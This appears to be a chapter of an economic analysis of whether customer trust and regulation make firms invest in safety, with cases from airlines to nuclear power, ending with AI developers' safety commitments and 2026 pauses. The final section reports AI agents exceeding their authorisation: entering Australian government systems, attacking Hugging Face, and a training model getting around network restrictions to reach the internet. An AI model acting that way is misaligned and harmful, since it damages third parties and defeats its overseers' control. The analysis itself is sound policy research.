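Here θ is the dollar cost the passenger attaches to being in a crash, p₁ and p₂ are the fares of the safer and the less safe airline, and S₁ and S₂ are their chances of completing a flight without a crash. Suppose the safer airline charges $5 more and has a crash risk of one in a million, compared with two in a million for the other. A passenger whose θ is above $5 million should pay the extra $5. But a passenger who thinks the airlines are equally safe will choose the cheaper one, so the safer airline can't recover its costs.

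Savage thinks passengers can recognise a notoriously dangerous airline but can't rank the ordinary ones. Airlines rarely advertise their crash rates, since doing so might put people off flying altogether. This is a realistic fear. In Taiwan between 1981 and 1999, an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, but its rivals also lost 5%.

Aircraft makers sell to airlines, which know far more about planes than passengers do. In May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10% in four days, and by another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every DC-10. Yet a study of 18 routes found no systematic change in how many passengers chose the plane in the following six months. After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, one in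 three travellers who would normally have booked the plane avoided it for the first two weeks. By eight weeks after the crash, bookings were within 10% of their old level.

Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that manufacturers lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that cast doubt on the aircraft's structure. He argues that regulation and lawsuits can't explain the whole loss, so market forces must play some part. Rose replies that a 1979 crash probably inflates his average, and that investors may have been reacting to the FAA rather than to any loss of reputation.

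An airline's finances also seem to affect its safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She used a statistical model for rare events to relate each year's accidents to the previous year's operating margin, controlling for flight length, experience and conditions such as Alaskan weather. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, though this estimate was just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The link was stronger when she compared each airline with itself over time, so differences in management quality between airlines probably don't fully explain it.

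The effect seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest. Regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, or those airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year. A struggling airline may also have too little future profit to protect, as reputation theory suggests. But in a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, summarised by BYU, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Those close to their profit target had more accidents, perhaps because small savings on safety could help them reach it.

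Public fear may have improved air safety more through politics than by reducing ticket sales. In the year to September 1989, the *New York Times* ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets and only seven about cancer. Rose suggests that this preoccupation may ultimately explain the industry's high standards. When the FAA tightened its rules for small commuter airlines in the late 1970s, their passenger death rate fell by more than half.

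### Recalls, seat belts and airbags

A car recall makes it clear which company made the faulty product. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied American recalls between 1967 and 1981 and estimated that shareholders lost about twelve times the direct cost of a recall. Rival carmakers' shares fell too. Investors expect some recalls, so share prices reflect part of the cost before a recall is announced. If investors saw a one-in-ten chance of a major recall in any two weeks, the fall in the share price at the announcement would show only 90% of the loss. Jarrell and Peltzman found that allowing for this made little difference, and concluded that shareholders' losses were enough to deter carmakers from selling dangerous cars.

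Later studies cast doubt on this result. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly, 1988) re-examined the same recalls after correcting problems in the sample, and found little evidence of significant losses for either the carmaker or its rivals. *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) examined 91 major recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at in the previous year. Share prices recovered most of their losses about a week later. The remaining losses were largely at Chrysler, then a vulnerable company, and in 1977 and 1978, when the government was enforcing the recall programme vigorously. Investors may therefore have worried more about the regulator than about how customers would react.

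Even a large loss won't deter a company that doesn't expect to get caught. Suppose a weaker part saves a carmaker $20 on each of 1.5 million cars, or $30 million in all. If the chance of a recall is one in five, using the part loses money on average only if a recall would cost more than $150 million. Managers may also see no connection between safety and the share price. Bromiley and Marcus mention a financial officer at Ford who noticed that its shares fell on the day a court acquitted the company in a trial over the Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss.

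Newer studies still disagree. Stephan, in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, found no significant effect from 201 American car recalls between 1980 and 2016. But *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 recalls in various industries between 1990 and 2014, found significant losses. Rival firms' shares rose briefly, apparently because investors expected some customers to switch to them rather than lose confidence in the whole industry.

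The history of seat belts shows more directly what buyers would pay for. Ford offered belts as an option on its 1956 cars and advertised safety heavily, but by a commonly repeated count, only about 2% of buyers chose them. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell, though Chevrolet also had a popular new engine. Federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s, before states began requiring drivers to wear them, only about one in seven did. Cost can't have been the reason the rest didn't, since they already had the belts.

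Airbags also sold poorly at first. General Motors prepared to sell about 100,000 cars a year with them in the mid-1970s, but sold only about 10,000 over three model years. By the late 1980s, Chrysler was fitting driver's airbags as standard and advertising them. Buyers had evidently become more interested, perhaps because they had heard of people saved by airbags. But the government had already given carmakers a reason to install airbags by requiring either those or automatic belts, and Congress later made front airbags compulsory from the 1998 model year.

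### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene inspection results as a letter grade in the window. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants before and after the change, using inspection scores, sales and hospital records. Scores improved by about 5%. Customers also began to respond to differences in hygiene, and sales rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California, and Jin and Leslie showed that the drop wasn't just because customers had moved to cleaner restaurants.

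This became a standard example of how disclosure can make firms safer, but the health result is now in serious doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, 2019) used more data and found that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced. When the outbreak ended, illness also fell in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

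The new evidence is compatible with the finding that customers responded to the grades, but it suggests that restaurants can earn better grades without making fewer people ill. Inspectors may have been generous to restaurants just below the cut-off for an A, or owners may have fixed what inspectors check rather than what causes most infections.

Reputation also mattered before restaurants posted hygiene grades. In a later paper, Jin and Leslie found that chain restaurants tended to be cleaner than independent ones, and that independent restaurants were cleaner in areas with more repeat customers. Hygiene scores still improved after restaurants began posting grades.

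### Why people stayed on Facebook

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Surveys by the Ponemon Institute, which studies privacy, found that the share of American users who thought Facebook was committed to protecting their personal information fell from 79% in 2017 to 27% a week after the news broke.

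Facebook nevertheless grew from 1.40 billion daily users in December 2017 to 1.52 billion a year later, and its revenue rose by 37% in 2018. Its daily users in Europe fell by about 1% between the spring and the autumn before recovering, but a new European privacy law that took effect in the same period may have contributed to the drop. In the United States, however, Pew Research Center found that about a quarter of users had deleted the app from their phones during the previous year, though many of them may have kept their accounts and used the website instead.

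One explanation is that people stay on social media because everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) tested this by offering more than 1,000 American college students real money to give up their accounts for four weeks. On average, a TikTok user wanted $59 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. A student who leaves alone misses what friends are sharing, so a platform can keep users who would rather it didn't exist.

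The experiment didn't include Facebook and wasn't about privacy, so it can't show how many people stayed after the scandal for this reason. But it shows why user numbers can be a poor guide to what users think of a company. Distrust cost Facebook more through the government, which fined it $5 billion in 2019, than through users leaving.

### When buyers can make a firm safer

Buyers have the most influence when they can see a failure, know which company is to blame, suffer the harm themselves and can easily switch.

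| Case | Can buyers see the failure? | Is the blame clear? | Does it harm the buyer? | Can buyers switch easily? | How did buyers respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline crashes | Yes | Often not | Yes | On many routes | Weakly, for a few months |
| Car defects | Usually only after a recall | Usually | Yes, and sometimes others | At the next purchase | Disputed |
| Restaurants with posted grades | They see the grade | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sales followed the grades |
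| Facebook's data scandal | Only after news reports | Partly | Yes, but few noticed any harm | No | Hardly at all |

Airlines meet most of these conditions, yet they lost few customers. Customers can see failures and still learn little about how careful a company is if the failures are very rare. A restaurant's grade, by contrast, gives customers some information about its kitchen even when nobody has fallen ill.

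Ordinary chatbot errors, such as an invented refund policy, meet every condition if the business using the chatbot can change developers when its contract ends. Misuse meets few of them, because the victim of a cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used and may not be a customer of its developer. The attack on Hugging Face was visible, and OpenAI accepted that its models were responsible. But the victim was another company, and OpenAI's revenue seems to have kept growing.

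Published grades for AI models could help buyers judge dangers they can't see. The Los Angeles evidence suggests checking whether better grades lead to fewer accidents, since a developer could also raise its grades by training its models to do well on the test.

Switching is also harder when computing power is scarce. A careful developer may lack the capacity to serve customers who want to leave a careless one, much as an airline unhappy with Boeing may have to wait years for planes from Airbus.

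## Other industries: when firms adopted common safety standards

Drug makers also race each other to market and lose sales with each month of delay, yet they don't skip clinical trials to get ahead. Askell and colleagues mainly credit regulators, courts and customers for this. An American company, for example, can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so skipping the trials would keep the drug off the market. In 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress first required drug makers to show that new products were safe.

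Askell and colleagues accept that something else might explain the difference, for example that building a big lead may not be the best strategy in these industries. They also mention worries about hasty development of nanotechnology in food. This fits their explanation if newer industries have had less time to acquire strict rules. But the drug industry has regulators, courts and customers all at once, so we can't tell from it how much each contributes. Other industries have adopted common standards with and without a regulator behind them, and researchers have measured some of the results.

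### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sets standards and inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies' plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

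Rees credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that INPO had unusual advantages. The industry had few operators, and government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that closed a reactor for repairs was unlikely to lose customers to a rival. INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down.

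Insurance gave operators another reason to care about each other's safety. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the financial protection that the law required for each plant at about $660 million. Much of this would come from payments that every operator would owe after a serious accident at any plant. The operators also jointly own an insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves, and it considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. A poor rating can therefore cost an operator money even if its customers never hear about it, since INPO doesn't publish the ratings.

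INPO's success is hard to confirm from the number of disasters. The United States has had no meltdown at a commercial reactor since 1979, but about 100 reactors operating for about 47 years amount to only some 4,700 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, there would be a 62% chance of seeing none in that time. If INPO had made reactors ten times safer, the chance would be 95%. The record is compatible with both rates, so researchers look at more common events, such as unplanned emergency shutdowns.

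After many states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of US commercial reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Catherine Hausman (2014) tested whether pressure for profit makes reactors more dangerous. She used shutdowns and other measures of safety to compare changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. She found that safety improved after the sales, and that the reactors also generated more electricity.

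Hausman's article *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) explains that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour earns $1.2 million a day, so a ten-day shutdown costs it $12 million. A price-regulated utility could often pass much of that loss on to its customers, but an independent producer must bear it.

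Nuclear power is a serious challenge to the view that a firm with all the customers it needs will neglect safety. A nuclear plant can usually sell everything it generates, so extra demand is worth little to it. But an accident that shuts the plant down destroys capacity, which is what it is short of. An AI developer with a queue of customers would likewise lose a lot if a faulty model forced it to take its service offline. It would lose much less from an attack on someone else's network that left its own service running.

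Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, dispute the size of the improvement. After correcting several problems with the data and methods of earlier research, they find that selling a plant had a much smaller and less significant effect on emergency shutdowns. Shutdown counts could also be misleading if managers under pressure to keep selling electricity kept reactors running when they should have stopped them. The new owners still had to satisfy INPO and the regulator, so Hausman's result suggests that profit-seeking companies can run reactors safely under an enforced standard, but it doesn't show how they would behave without one.

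### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to King and Lenox, industry polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association required all its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care. The programme aimed to improve the public's opinion of chemical companies by making them safer, so it is a good test of whether firms invest in safety when they need public trust.

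The programme included more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the reports. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but had never expelled one. Competition law also limits how far rival companies can punish each other for breaking an agreement.

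King and Lenox studied 3,606 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions data that plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and products. Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others. Members reduced their emissions no faster than non-members, and in some calculations more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between plants, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

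Joining the programme could make a careless company look much like a careful one, so that outsiders put less pressure on it to improve. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The improvement sped up after the programme began, but mainly among non-members, possibly because critics turned their attention to them.

Comparing members with non-members can be misleading because companies chose whether to join. A company might have joined because it was struggling to cut its pollution, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this partly by looking at a company's other plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. That pressure shouldn't directly change how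 much its Louisiana plant pollutes, so any effect there probably comes from membership.

A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equaled roughly four years of progress. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7% to 9% in pollution per employee, in only some of its calculations. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

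The results for accidents were different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. That figure is probably too high, because it implies that without the programme members would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar ones, they found that the programme prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that would be worthwhile, and they put the savings at $180 million a year.

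Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* explains why Responsible Care might have prevented accidents but not pollution. Accidents raise a company's liability and insurance costs, and managers can prevent many of them by being more attentive. Reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law didn't restrict some of the chemicals involved. The programme therefore seems to have worked best where companies already had something to lose. By analogy, a voluntary AI standard might reduce errors that annoy paying customers but do little about harm to other people.

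The chemical industry later made its programme stricter by requiring members, from 2005, to have independent auditors certify their systems for managing safety and pollution. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found that certification had no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. In a preliminary draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) also found no significant effect on emissions.

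One reason may be that the auditors certified companies' procedures, and a company with good procedures can still pollute heavily. The programme also had less to add by then. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

Responsible Care may still have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one company's accident harmed other chemical companies more after a major crisis, but less once the industry had set up the programme. Members gained some of the protection they wanted even though their pollution hadn't fallen any faster. As with the publicity campaign described earlier, the need for trust can lead firms to invest in reassurance instead of safety.

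### Who pays the auditor

Certification also fails if auditors have a reason to lie. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) found that auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the legal limit for particulates, when 59% actually did.

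Duflo and colleagues then ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient auditor. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' reports. The researchers found that the auditors reported more honestly and the plants then cut their pollution.

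The experiment changed both how auditors got their work and who checked it, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve alone. The auditors also had a clear standard and instruments to measure against it. An AI developer that picks and pays its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest, but paying evaluators from a central fund would solve only part of the problem. Two honest evaluators might still disagree about whether a model is safe, because they have no measurable standard like a particulate limit.

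### The limit on Boeing's production

Boeing is the clearest example of a regulator limiting a company's growth over safety. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX in mid-air. The FAA responded by limiting production of the plane to 38 a month. Boeing had built more than 50 a month before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 grounded it for nearly two years.

Boeing had plenty of customers. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports a backlog of more than 6,200 commercial planes at the end of April 2026. An airline ordering a new 737 MAX would have to wait until the 2030s. Stephanie Pope, who runs the airliner business, said before an air show in July 2026, "Demand is not our issue" (Khaleej Times, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, 2026). Winning the trust of a few more airlines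 would mostly have added to the backlog.

The FAA's limit gave safety a value that didn't depend on these customers. In the earlier model of a single firm, capacity K was fixed. Suppose instead that the regulator allows a higher capacity, K(s), when the firm spends more on safety. If the firm has more customers than it can serve, it should now keep spending until

κ·K′(s) − L′(s) = 1

Here κ is the value of one more unit of capacity, K′(s) is the extra capacity that another dollar of safety spending brings, and −L′(s) is the amount that dollar saves on the firm's own accidents. The first term is zero unless a regulator makes capacity depend on safety spending. The firm then has a reason to invest in safety because capacity is scarce, which is also why trust was worthless to it before.

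Suppose Boeing makes $10 million on each plane. Raising production from 38 to 42 planes a month would earn it an extra $480 million a year. A quality programme that got the FAA to approve the increase six months sooner would be worth $240 million, even if no airline noticed any improvement.

The FAA allowed the increase to 42 in October 2025 and approved a further increase to 47 in May 2026, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. AviationPros describes the October decision as lifting the cap, but The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes output as still "capped at 42" the following May. Either way, Boeing had to complete a review with the FAA before raising production further. In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 planes after an eight-month safety review (Walsh, *FAA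 Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026).

The regulator's limit didn't always restrict Boeing's production. For much of 2024, the company built fewer than the permitted 38 planes a month, partly because of a strike. By September 2026, a shortage of wings was slowing the move to 47 a month, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. When a strike or a shortage of parts keeps production below the permitted rate, a higher limit has no immediate value to the company, though it may still work towards one if it expects those problems to end.

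Some evidence suggests that Boeing changed how it works. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said its main 737 factory could not reach 57 planes a month "with our current safety and quality processes", which is partly why it added another production line elsewhere. But this evidence comes from Boeing itself, and it is too early to know whether the new planes have fewer serious faults. The FAA imposed the limit only after the door plug failed, although it had overseen Boeing throughout the period of the two fatal crashes.

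### Which of these conditions AI has

These cases differ most in what happened to a company that didn't meet the standard:

| Case | Trigger | Who enforced the standard? | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs in the United States | Deaths from a poisonous medicine | Government regulator | No approval, no sales | Companies test before they sell |
| Nuclear operators | Three Mile Island | INPO, backed by the regulator and an insurer | Higher premiums, possible shutdown | Rees credits it with a large improvement |
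| Responsible Care before 2005 | Bhopal and public distrust | Trade association | Expulsion, never used | No reduction in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Doubts about the programme's credibility | Association and outside auditors | Loss of certification | No significant further effect found |
| Gujarat's auditors | Evidence of false reports | Regulator and researchers | Less chance to hide violations | More honest reports, less pollution |
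| Boeing | Door-plug failure | Government regulator | Lower production | Changes in production, effect on accidents unknown |

The table is not a fair sample of safety standards, and it could make self-regulation look better or worse than it is. Jennifer Nash reviewed the environmental codes of American trade associations and finds that codes have emerged only in industries that people considered untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. These industries may have worse problems than others, which could make their codes look ineffective, and nobody can count the disasters that a good standard prevented. But researchers seldom study standards that companies discussed and then abandoned, so the table may also leave out failures.

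Andrew King, who co-wrote two of the chemical studies, draws similar lessons from research on self-regulation. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that effective programmes rely on clear, impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. They also let members negotiate new rules as circumstances change. The disappointing results of outside certification in the chemical industry suggest that impartial checks aren't enough if they examine the wrong thing.

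Askell and colleagues argue that AI companies can cooperate on safety more easily when they trust each other, all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, all lose a lot if nobody does, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by cheating. Nuclear operators came close to meeting all five conditions, because another utility could rarely take their customers and a second accident like Three Mile Island might have ended the whole industry.

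Frontier AI developers share some of these advantages. Like nuclear operators, they are few, and a large enough disaster would hurt them all. But they compete for the same customers and researchers, so a developer that alone takes extra care may lose both to its rivals. Their reputations are also less closely linked than those of the chemical companies were, since users moved from ChatGPT to Claude after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Unlike nuclear operators, who had good reason to fear one another's accidents, an AI developer might even hope to gain from a rival's.

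AI also has few enforcers comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the FAA. The European Commission can restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it, but the American accord of September 2026 is voluntary. King and Lenox suggest that a standard needs "informed outsiders" to enforce it, because a trade association is a poor judge of its own members. Such outsiders are hard to find in AI because much of the expertise is inside the companies.

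A regulator could copy the FAA and limit how much computing power a developer may use until it passes a safety review. The developer would then lose sales even if customers were waiting. But FAA inspectors can compare a finished plane with an approved design, and there is no approved design for AI models. If the safety test were poor, the limit would reward developers for passing it, whether or not their models were safe.

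## What AI developers have spent, promised and done

The leading AI developers don't publish how many people they employ to make their systems safe. When they declined to tell Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate the number. Olson reported the results in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so these people made up at most 3.4% of their staff.

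The estimate could be wrong in either direction. According to Mint, which also ran the column, Glass.ai counted generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report flaws for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts. But it probably missed employees whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, though none offered its own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the true number, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams.

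The share of staff who work on safety depends on who is counted. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which covers only technical safety work, lists 15 full-time positions at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. If the companies are right that Glass.ai's count is too low, and the true total is, say, three times as high, the share is about 10%.

Figures for computing power are even harder to find. In 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research, and it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to do this work. Within a year, both had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

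### Why a low share doesn't prove underinvestment

A company that hires 1,000 salespeople lowers the share of its staff who work on safety without making its models more dangerous. Important research also doesn't always need many people. At Google DeepMind, a core team of roughly a dozen, out of about 4,000 employees, did the work on protein folding that won a Nobel Prize. Every developer can use published safety research, so the total amount matters more than any one company's share.

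Staff numbers also don't reflect delayed releases, which may be the most expensive safety measure. If a new model would add $10 billion a year to a developer's profit, holding it back for six weeks would cost about $1.15 billion, as much as employing 1,150 researchers for a year at $1 million each.

To show that a developer invests too little in safety, one has to show that more spending would prevent more harm than it costs. Jones attempts this by estimating that the United States should spend at least $310 billion a year on AI safety. If each of the 373 people Glass.ai counted cost $5 million a year, including computing power, the four companies would be spending about $1.9 billion, or 0.6% of that. Even if the true headcount were ten times higher, they would be spending only about 6%. This comparison is as uncertain as Jones's estimate, but it is more informative than the 3.4%.

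### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have also promised to hold back dangerous models, and competition has shaped what they will promise. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements."

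OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The criticism is understandable, because the condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when rivals are careless. If a terrorist can already get help from another company's model, one more such model may add little danger. The promise to remain more protective limits the damage, because OpenAI could move towards the rival's standard but not below it. However, if a third company had even weaker safeguards, OpenAI could then justify weakening its own again.

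Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures, according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. But the policy also left the company some room to loosen its safeguards if others pressed ahead recklessly.

Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses than binding the company in advance would.

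The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't yet arisen. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

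Anthropic still makes some promises about delay, but they depend on what its competitors do. The main ones apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
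| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one is careless | No specific commitment, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

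Most models of the race describe the situation in the last row, where a promise to pause would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic also warns that it often won't have the information to tell which situation it is in.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, points out that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards, and that it added regular reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic admits in the policy that work towards those goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and hopes that publishing the goals will make the work harder to neglect. GovAI's first reaction was still rather negative. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and expect it to make some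 effort but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

That expectation seems reasonable if promises are the only evidence. A company that can rewrite its own rules will keep the expensive ones only as long as it wants to. In April 2026, however, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate, and by the end of the year it had done so.

### The pauses of 2026

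When Glass.ai made its count in March 2026, former employees of AI companies said they had rarely seen a company hold back a model over safety. By the end of November, OpenAI had paused training twice and shelved a model, and Anthropic had delayed its next model. These decisions are the best evidence against the view that developers with plenty of customers won't invest in safety.

Most of these decisions followed incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. In June, an OpenAI agent researching health spending entered four Australian government systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. There is also evidence of the danger from outside the companies. In cybersecurity trials by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised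 actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs.

OpenAI announced its first pause in August. It gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources towards safety. Some training stopped for two weeks, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

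Fear of loss could explain this pause. OpenAI had just learned that its models could damage another company, which might sue, and the next victim might be a bank or a hospital. But OpenAI may also have been following its own framework, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level. This rule was voluntary, and OpenAI could have rewritten it, as Anthropic rewrote its own. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have stopped without the attack, or without the rule.

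The second pause began after September 20, when a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. By then the company was under pressure. Australian authorities had criticised it for taking almost three months to report the June incident, and the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government sites.

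Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rivals when he spoke at a staff meeting earlier in September, after several resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers. A company has reason to listen to its researchers when they can easily find work elsewhere.

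Customers are the least likely explanation. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had left it short of computing power. This was two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's revenue seemed to be growing fast, so it had little reason to stop training to win more customers.

The same shortage of computing power may have reduced the revenue developers lost by pausing. If a developer already sells all the computing power it has, a new model that mainly attracts more customers adds little revenue, unless the developer can charge more or the model is cheaper to run. Stopping a training run may also free chips to serve customers who are waiting. Scarce computing power therefore reduces what a developer gains from trust, but it can also reduce the revenue it loses by waiting. A developer that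 waits would still fall behind its competitors.

In a November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had hurt OpenAI competitively. They gave it as an example of how hard it is to hold back without knowing whether other developers apply similar standards (Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) summarises the essay).

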